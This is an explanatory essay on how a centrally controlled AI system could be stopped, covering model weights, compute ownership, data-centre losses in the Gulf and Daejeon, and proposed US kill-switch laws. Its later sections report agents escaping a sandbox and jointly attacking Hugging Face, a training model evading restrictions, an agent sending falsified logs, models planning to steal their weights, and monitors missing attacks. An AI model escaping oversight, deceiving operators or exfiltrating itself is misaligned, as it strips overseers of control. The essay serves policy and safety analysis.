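# Resisting a Centrally Controlled AI System: Physical and Political Means, and the Effect of Distributed Deployment

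## What it means to resist an AI system

Resisting an AI system means trying to stop it, interrupt it, restrict its uses or put it under someone else's control, either against the wishes of whoever runs it or when nobody really runs it any longer. The question mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable of their day, which a few companies run from large data centres. This concentration may make a system easier to resist, because opponents could put pressure on its owners, suppliers or staff, and it has known buildings and a legal address. It may also make the system more dangerous, because whoever controls it might answer to very few people. How far each of these is true depends on what the system physically consists of, who controls it, and what the people resisting it want to achieve.

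### How developers make, store and run a model

A model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, software feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong output to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second, lighter stage, called post-training, fits the model to particular uses, for example by rewarding good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

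Training an AI model produces a set of computer files containing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence, and treats them as something a thief could take. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips, which compute an answer to each request, a process called inference. The same files can run on a thousand machines at once, and each copy works as well as the original. Developers add other software to the model to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. An AI agent is a system whose added software lets the model plan, use tools and pursue a goal with little supervision.

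Running a model takes far less compute than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the places that can run a system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that can produce one.

A model survives the destruction of the chips it runs on if a copy of its weights exists elsewhere. If a fire destroyed a data centre's chips and every copy of the weights in the building, a controller with a backup at another site would lose capacity but could resume without retraining the model once it found other chips. That may take a while, since chips are expensive and scarce. If every copy of the weights were deleted instead, the controller would still have its chips but would face months of retraining.

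Developers have their own reasons to keep copies of their models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. A retired Claude model is therefore switched off but not deleted. When a model's weights are open, anyone may download them, and even the developer cannot recall the copies.

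### Three meanings of "centralised"

People who call an AI system centralised may mean that it has one controller, that few copies of its weights exist, or that it runs at few sites. The three often go together, but they don't have to.

A company that runs one model in forty data centres has many sites and many copies, but one instruction from headquarters can change what happens in all of them. Claude comes close to this. Anthropic offers it on the three largest cloud platforms, run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on a platform of its own. In every region where Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers such models, it keeps a separate account for each model provider and makes a full copy of the provider's software there. Providers have no access to these accounts, so Anthropic cannot enter the machines that run its model on AWS.

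Even so, one decision made two models unavailable at every site. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received a US export-control order on June 12, 2026, barring foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running. The cloud companies presumably had to carry out their part of the shutdown.

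Several parties can also have power over a single site. xAI built the Colossus 1 supercomputer near Memphis in 2024, and SpaceX obtained it by acquiring xAI (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference*, 2026). In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of its capacity, which Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) puts at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts. SpaceX therefore owns the site, while Anthropic controls the model. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) observes that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. This arrangement gives SpaceX real power over Colossus 1 but not over copies of Claude running elsewhere.

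The number of copies of a model can also differ from the number of sites that run it. Developers can link several data centres for one training or inference job, so a single copy could in principle run across three buildings. A laboratory that has published its model's weights may serve the model from only one room, while outsiders hold perhaps thousands of copies.

Each means of resistance acts on a different target. A court order acts on a controller, physical damage affects a site, and only deletion removes a copy.

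### What the people resisting might want

The most demanding aim is to stop a system permanently. To achieve this, either no usable copy can remain, or nobody who holds a copy can have both the chips and the desire to run it.

Interrupting the system requires much less, and it can be a bargaining tool even when everyone expects the system to come back. The two Anthropic models were off for under three weeks, their weights stayed intact, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced their return for July 1. The pause still had lasting effects. The government had acted on a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic used the time to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models.

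Other people would accept that the system keeps running and want only to limit its uses. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic would not let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In that dispute, the system's controller set the limit and a powerful customer fought it. Limits can also apply to who uses a system. Mythos 5, for example, returned first to a select group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

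The fourth aim is to change who controls the system. A sale, a court ruling, a new law or a coup could do that without anyone moving the hardware. Stealing the weights only partly fits this aim, because it adds a second controller and the original one loses only exclusive control.

These aims can work against each other. Someone who wants a public body to take over a system needs its chips and weights intact, so wrecking the data centre would destroy what they want to take over. A change of owner does little for someone who wants the system gone forever, unless the new owner agrees to delete it.

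### An obedient AI and a rogue AI

An obedient AI does what a company, a government or a small group tells it to do, so the opponent is whoever controls it. Controllers can lose money, their staff may refuse to work, and in most countries the law binds them, at least formally. But they also have reasons to keep the system running, and a government has police to guard the buildings that house it.

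A rogue AI acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from misuse and ordinary breakdown, which both "have owners who can be ordered to act". The company, the state and the public would probably want much the same thing against a rogue system, so there would be much less political conflict over resisting it. But there is nobody to fine, sue or vote out, and a capable system might hide, copy itself or deceive the staff responsible for stopping it.

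The distinction between the two is not always clear. In a scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, and sends the firm falsified logs. The firm is an owner that a court could order to act, but it sincerely believes that nothing is wrong.

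How close we are to the rogue case is still disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, judged that systems at that time lacked the capabilities for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls during a test and together compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gary McGraw, a security researcher cited in The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), blames a very badly engineered sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which developers test software, and rejects talk of a runaway AI. The weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but they still acted outside human control for a while when they attacked a third party.

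### "Just unplug it"

People often reply to worries of either kind that we could simply pull the plug. President Trump made a similar point in September 2026, saying that there would always be something to stop a misbehaving robot: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), which reported the remark, answered that strong AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug.

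Two specialists think an AI system can be shut off under limited conditions. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, who calls a local cutoff "technically trivial" and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, thinks an emergency switch is feasible, in theory and in practice, for a centralised system that depends wholly on its operator. In an AFP report that TV3 ran in Lithuanian as *Mokslininkai įspėja*, he says this becomes much harder once AI programs have permission to direct other software and machines.

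Unplugging also involves more than one act. Colgan and colleagues list the responses to an out-of-control system in order of escalation, starting with detection. Next, the developer or cloud provider can cut the network connection and revoke the system's passwords and access tokens, the developer can shut down the model, and the data centre's operator can close the facility. If those steps fail, the authorities can try to force network companies to disconnect the site. Their last step is to try to have its grid electricity cut, because this is the most costly and least precise option.

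Whichever step people choose, the popular claim is true only if five conditions all hold. The evidence on each, discussed below, varies with the opponent and how widely the system has spread.

1. Someone notices in time. In one test of Anthropic's automated monitoring, with 40 simulated attacks built for the purpose and ten trials, the monitors never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight every time, Axios reports.
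2. That person has access to the machines, the accounts or the people who run them. In the scenario of the mid-sized firm, the original developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware.
3. That person is willing to act. Shutting down a model means shutting down revenue, as If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* points out in an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.
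4. That person, and everyone else who depends on the system, can bear the cost. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told AFP that cutting off computing power becomes a harder remedy as institutions automate more of their work, because the legitimate uses stop too.
5. No copy survives that someone, or the system itself, can start again. If an AI were spreading self-replicating malicious software, Papernot said, defenders would have to stop all the copies at the same moment, device by device.

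An interruption requires only the first four of these, while permanent removal also requires the fifth. This is partly why Vermeer can call interruption trivial at the local scale.

People who say we can simply unplug an AI system usually assume that its operator wants it off. That assumption fits a rogue AI whose developer still has working controls, but not an obedient AI whose controller wants it on. The controller has the best access to the switch, so someone else has to gain control of the switch or make the controller use it.

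## Where frontier AI runs, and what the loss of a data centre does

A handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips, but they spread them across many sites, and the largest site probably holds only a few percent of the total. An order to one of the owners could therefore affect far more AI than a fire or a missile at one site. How much losing a site matters depends mostly on whether there is a copy of the system, and free chips to run it, elsewhere.

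### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute (the capacity of specialised AI chips) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers because each owns a very large fleet of data centres.

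Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so these shares are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from the number of chips each manufacturer appears to have sold and assigns them to buyers. Nvidia, the biggest seller, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the hyperscalers and checks the result against each company's equipment spending, according to its *Methodology*.

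Chips also differ a lot in speed, so the researchers convert them all into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers use. They divide each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast but imprecise kind of calculation, by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The totals may be inaccurate because a chip's speed on real jobs can differ quite a bit from the peak speed on its data sheet.

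The figures also count a chip from roughly when its maker books the sale, although a data centre may take weeks or months to install it, and they leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That would be about a third of China's compute but only about 3% of the world's, so smuggling can't change the hyperscalers' share by much. It does mean that outsiders can't name the owners of some compute.

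Owning chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
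| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to companies that own enormous amounts of it, but they have to share it with other work, such as selecting advertisements.

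The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, so the five developers used between 38% and 51% of the working total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly concludes that the five together probably used less than half and OpenAI alone about 10% to 15%. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, to people running open-weight models and to AI other than language models, such as image generation and recommendations.

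The leading laboratories' share of the world's compute may well grow. OpenAI's data centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then rise by a third each year and reach roughly 80% within five years. The calculation is deliberately naive, since nobody knows whether those growth rates can last, but it shows how quickly compute now spread among many users could become concentrated.

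A laboratory's own compute total can leave out machines that run its models. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's models on hardware that OpenAI doesn't operate, and Epoch AI thinks the Microsoft hardware alone might add about 25% to OpenAI's compute. Anthropic is in a similar position with AWS.

### How many places the chips are in

Counting sites is harder than counting chips. The newest version of Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres has 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power available to the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database estimates that the tracked sites held 46% of the world's working AI compute on December 3, 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records a September estimate of 44%, across 86 sites.

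The tracked sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Researchers find and measure data centres using satellite images, building permits and companies' own statements. They work out how much power a site can supply to its hardware, guess which chips the owner has installed, and use both to estimate the site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that a power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. This is accurate enough to tell a huge site from a medium one, but not to rank sites of similar size.

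The database mostly leaves out sites below about 100 megawatts, which are hard to find and could add up to a lot of compute. It focuses on data centres that opened in 2024 or later, and its coverage is best in the United States. It's often unclear who uses a site or how much of it they use, because cloud companies and their tenants tend to keep these arrangements secret. So 99 is the number of large sites that one group has found. The rest of the world's compute is in an unknown number of other sites, most of them probably smaller.

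According to Epoch AI, the largest known site, which belongs to SpaceX, has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Its power is about 8% of the tracked total. If the tracked sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, and untracked sites have about as much compute per megawatt, then the largest site has nearly 4% of the world's AI compute. Given the confidence interval above, its share could be between about 2% and 6%. The five largest sites together have about 28% of the tracked power, which on the same assumptions would be around 13% of the world's AI compute.

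These sites are growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest project it tracks should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. It isn't clear that this growth is concentrating AI in fewer places. The record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, while the world's total compute roughly tripled in 2025. If both trends hold, the biggest site's share of the world's compute will rise slowly.

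Epoch AI counts a group of AI buildings as one data centre if they have the same hardware owner or operator and stand near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. The buildings need not be linked by a network. Some of the 99 sites are therefore whole campuses, where a fire in one building could leave the others running.

A single AI company's compute is more concentrated than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, Anthropic had around 500,000 H100-equivalents on one campus, about two-fifths of the compute it used, and SpaceXAI had some 550,000 at two facilities, nearly 90% of its total. Both companies have changed a good deal since then. Anthropic has signed large new contracts with several cloud companies and now rents capacity from SpaceX.

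Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share gives the US government legal power over most of the world's AI hardware, but that hardware may still be spread across the country.

The difference in site size between the United States and China is larger still. In early November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the compute of SpaceX's largest site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 5.5% of the newer figure for SpaceX's site. The Huawei site may not be China's largest, so this is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. The Huawei site has 170 megawatts of power, about 14% as much as the SpaceX site, so it gets only about 40% as much compute from each megawatt. Much of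 the gap therefore comes from the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

A smaller data centre makes it harder to train a frontier model or serve a billion people, but matters less for running a few copies. Even 81,000 H100-equivalents would support a very large amount of inference. A country doesn't need one of the world's largest data centres to keep a capable model running for its government and armed forces.

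### How a service carries on when a site fails

Cloud companies expect machines to break, and they arrange their data centres so that customers rarely notice. AWS groups its data centres into 39 geographic regions, each with at least three availability zones. An availability zone is one data centre or a cluster of them, far enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. The zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, according to Chan's Associated Press report *Iran's revenge* (2026). At that distance, data travels between them fast enough for a service to keep matching copies in two or three zones at once.

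Suppose a bank runs its app in three zones. Software regularly checks whether the machines in each zone respond, and divides incoming requests among those that do. If one zone stops responding, the software sends its share of the requests to the other two, which already have the bank's program and an up-to-date copy of its data. Engineers call this failover. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that data centres within a zone take over from one another every day, usually without anyone noticing, simply to balance the work.

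Losing a whole region is more serious. The bank then needs a copy of its program and data in another region, perhaps on another continent. Someone has to start the program there, load the data and direct customers to the new address. If the bank has practised this, it may take minutes or hours. If it has only an old backup, it loses everything recorded since then. Without any copy, it can't restart the program in the other region. Cloud companies generally leave this to the customer, because a second region costs more and many customers choose not to pay for it.

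A service needs spare capacity to absorb the loss of a data centre. Suppose an AI developer runs a chatbot from three sites of equal size. If the chatbot needs 60% of their combined capacity on a busy afternoon, losing one site still leaves 67%, and users may notice nothing. If it needs 90%, the remaining two sites can answer only about three-quarters of the requests. The service would keep running but be noticeably worse, and the developer could make people wait, move free users to a smaller model or turn some users away.

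AI systems are in some ways easier to move than banking systems. The weights don't change from one request to the next, so any site with a copy and enough suitable chips can answer requests. A chatbot's stored conversations need the same protection as a bank's records, but the model can work without them.

A developer that lost several hundred thousand AI chips would have difficulty replacing them. A company can rent a replacement for an ordinary web server within minutes, but AI chips were in short supply as of May 2026, and the hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. The developer might have to outbid other companies or wait. Building a replacement site would take much longer, although the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction. Epoch AI puts the cost at about $38 billion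 per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks.

Training is more fragile than inference because all the chips in a large run have to work in step. Developers regularly save the partly trained weights in files called checkpoints. If the site fails, the work since the last checkpoint is lost, but another site can resume from there if a copy was stored outside the building and the new site has a large enough block of linked chips. A developer with many small sites might be able to keep its products running but not finish training its next model.

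Users might therefore be the last to notice a loss of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. In principle, a company with that split could lose half its chips and keep all its products running at full strength by stopping research and training. In practice it probably couldn't do this completely, because chips differ and the surviving ones may be in the wrong places, but a company that depends on revenue from customers would have a strong reason to try. If it did, damage to a data centre would delay the next system more than it would interrupt the present one, and so would do little for people who wanted the present one switched off.

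### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The availability-zone design failed on a large scale in March 2026. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and several Gulf states. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that "objects" hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates on March 1 and started a fire. Around 60 AWS services in the region went down.

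By the next morning, a second of the UAE region's three zones had failed. In a March 2 notice quoted in MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*, AWS told customers that they could no longer start new work anywhere in the region, but that programs already running in the third zone should continue. AWS later confirmed that the attacks had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The company reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

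A design with three zones can usually absorb the loss of one. After two failed, the third had to take on far more work, and some of the data that customers needed was in the failed zones. The companies that reported outages included three large banks, two payment platforms and Careem, an app that millions of people in the UAE use for taxis and food, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), written for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography.

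Christian describes the disruption as regional and global, whereas Chan calls it localised and limited, and contrasts it with earlier AWS failures in which faulty software caused trouble around the world. Unlike an explosion, a software fault can reach every site that runs the same software. Chan's description seems closer to the evidence. All the businesses that Christian names operate in the Gulf, and AWS told its customers there to move to other regions, which it would be unlikely to have done if those regions were failing too.

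AWS's Bahrain region lasted longer than its UAE region, which gave customers time to leave. After the first Bahraini zone was damaged in March, AWS began advising customers to move their work elsewhere. Most had done so by April, when trouble in a second zone made the whole region unavailable, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, one UAE cloud data* (2026), carrying a Reuters report. UAE customers had about a day between the failure of one zone and the next.

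Banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside the country by law. Christian points out that those customers couldn't legally restore their services abroad, so they had to put up with the outage. A government that insisted on running its AI model only on its own soil would gain control over the system, but it also couldn't restore it abroad, which would be the easiest way to save it.

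Recovery has been slow and partial. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that on April 30 AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months. By mid-September AWS had said that it couldn't restore access to its Bahrain region, or to anything customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones. It said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised more news about Bahrain in early 2027.

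Most customers had nonetheless got their services back by then. According to an AWS statement in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers six months after*, they had restored backups in other regions or copied over data they could still reach. The customers who permanently lost data were those who had kept it only at the damaged sites.

The Iranian strikes don't show what happens when a frontier AI site is lost. The Amazon and Oracle data centres they hit weren't AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), which also says the Gulf was probably never going to host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. Amazon could move some banks and a taxi app elsewhere, but it might have had more trouble finding room for a customer that needed half a million AI chips.

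Even so, the strikes make it fairly clear that an AI system with working copies in several distant regions would survive the loss of one site. People near the damaged site would lose access for a while, and everyone else might get slower answers if the developer had little spare capacity. The weights at the other sites would be intact and still under the developer's control. A state or other opponent that wanted to end the system would have to deal with those sites as well.

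### The fire in Daejeon

On September 26, 2025, an accidental fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, South Korea, a data centre that runs computer systems for much of the national government. The Interior Ministry first reported that 647 systems had gone offline, 96 of them because the fire had destroyed their equipment, and later raised the total to 709. People couldn't use their digital identity cards, post office banking stopped, and officials went back to paper for some of their work. Some important services returned within days, but the government needed about three months to restore all the systems.

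The government had backups for most of these systems, including copies at other sites, but it mostly lacked a second set of machines ready to take over. Staff had to find equipment, install the programs, load the data and test the result, system by system, so citizens had to wait for services even where the data had been backed up.

One system, G-Drive, had no backup outside the building. Civil servants used it to store their working documents online, and the fire destroyed 858 terabytes of them. Officials said the system was too large to back up elsewhere. Some of the documents also existed in other government systems or on people's own computers, but the rest were permanently lost.

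If a fire destroyed the only site running an AI system, the system could be recovered, like most of those at Daejeon, as long as a copy of the weights was stored elsewhere. It would be offline until its developer found other chips to run it on. If the only copy of the weights burned, the model would be lost, like the contents of G-Drive, and a retrained one wouldn't be exactly the same.

Size was the excuse for not backing up G-Drive, but a model is small enough to copy easily. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which is less than a four-hundredth of what G-Drive held and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A developer therefore has almost no technical reason to keep only one copy of a model's weights.

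A developer might keep only one copy of a model for security, because each extra copy is another that someone could steal. A company that sells its model through several cloud platforms has already accepted that risk, and losing any one building wouldn't erase its model. A loss like the G-Drive's is easier to imagine for a secret project, perhaps a military one, that trained a model in one place and kept the only copy there for fear of spies. An ordinary fire could then destroy the model.

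## Who can switch the system off, and why they might not

Several parties can stop a model that runs in company data centres. The developer can do it fastest and most completely, and a government can order the developer to do it. In June 2026, two of the world's most capable models went offline within hours of a government letter, so a shutdown is possible when the developer complies. It's much less clear that anyone would act in time if the system was earning money, if other people relied on it, or if nobody knew whether it had caused the problem.

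### Who can stop a hosted model

The developer can stop the model from answering requests, cancel users' access, or shut the model down on every machine the developer controls, and it can usually get its cloud partners to do the same. It needs no outside permission because it owns the model and its terms of service normally let it suspend accounts. It can't shut down copies running on machines outside its own and its partners' control, such as those made from downloaded open weights.

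A cloud company can turn off the machines it rents out, probably just as quickly, at one site or across its whole platform. If its rental contract gave it no good reason to do so, it could face a lawsuit and lose a very large customer. It can turn off only its own machines, so if Amazon stopped running Claude, the other platforms would keep running it.

In June, Amazon went to the government instead. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary. The order to Anthropic came about a day later. Amazon's report led to a shutdown on every platform, including its rivals', whether or not Amazon intended this.

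An electricity supplier can cut power only to a whole site, which would affect every customer in the building, whatever they were running. The computers might not stop at once, because large data centres have backup generators and some produce their own electricity. The supplier would also normally need a reason, such as an unpaid bill, a grid emergency or an official order.

A court can order a developer or cloud company to stop and can punish one that disobeys. But someone has to bring a case and persuade a judge, which usually takes days even in urgent cases and can take months if the other side fights. Courts can also undo a shutdown. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that wanted the models back, filed the first lawsuit over the June order on June 23, eleven days after the models went off. The government lifted its controls a week later.

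### How the US government stopped two models

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the department probably relied on its export regulations (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Those regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

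It isn't clear that the regulations go this far. When a person abroad uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on exporting weights wouldn't affect ordinary users. To reach them, the government would have to treat the use of the model, or its output, as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis.

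The shutdown was quick because Anthropic complied. It publicly disagreed with the order, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the company worked with the government to address its concerns and didn't challenge the controls in court. Another controller could have asked a judge to suspend the order. One willing to break the law could have left the models running until it was forced to stop, and the government would then have had to act against the cloud companies or the data centers.

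### Laws that would require an off switch

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models before release. The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The United States has no comparable law written for AI, though members of Congress have proposed several.

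The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It would cover AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the system to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down.

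The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI hiding its actions from a monitor, an AI pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The response would have to be proportionate, and could start with slowing the system or disabling one of its abilities. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and that officials would get no access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the weights, so the act doesn't provide for getting rid of a system permanently.

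A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines. A company that only just qualified would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it couldn't keep paying that for long. One earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay the fine out of revenue. The government could then sue it, but that would take longer.

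The bill's definitions leave out some of the systems that people might most want to stop. The revenue test excludes a secret military model or one that a company uses only internally. Almost all the triggers involve an AI doing something unintended, so the secretary would have little power over an obedient AI that did the harm its controller wanted. It's also doubtful whether the bill would cover the July attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. Lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion still applies once the agents have left the test. The draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

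Another bipartisan House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power is broader than the Kill Switch Act's because it could apply before an incident and to a model not yet sold.

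Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require an off switch but let the company decide when to use it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on September 16. Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. The bill would do little to stop a company that wanted to keep its model running, though it might help a company that had lost control of its model.

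Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a federal order would arrive in time to stop a cyberattack. He also says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might settle for the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His point about timing seems right for fast incidents. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, although the government could act sooner if it found out another way. His second objection is weaker, since a company can exceed a legal minimum, and without a minimum it may have no working switch.

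### Noticing in time

The July incident shows how much can happen before an operator steps in. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A monitor could in principle have read their messages, but OpenAI didn't stop the agents before they broke into another company's systems.

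A smaller incident on September 20 gives some idea of how long a shutdown can take. An OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. A person might need that long to read the logs and find someone with the authority to end an expensive run, but an AI agent can do a lot in that time.

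Both systems left signs that people or software could find. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smarter-than-human AI to be harder to catch, because it would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. They argue on the If Anyone Builds It site that by the time the operator noticed, the AI might already have code running on computers the operator couldn't reach. If they are right about the incentive, catching clumsy escapes in 2026 doesn't tell us much about catching later ones, but it does give developers practice and a chance to fix the weaknesses those escapes expose.

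They also think that companies explain away the warnings they do get. Developers have repeatedly seen models plan to steal their own weights during tests, and dismissed this by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Those explanations may well have been correct, and a developer that withdrew a model after every strange test result could hardly run one. But a company could give the same explanations when the danger was real, so it matters whether it has decided beforehand what would count as enough evidence.

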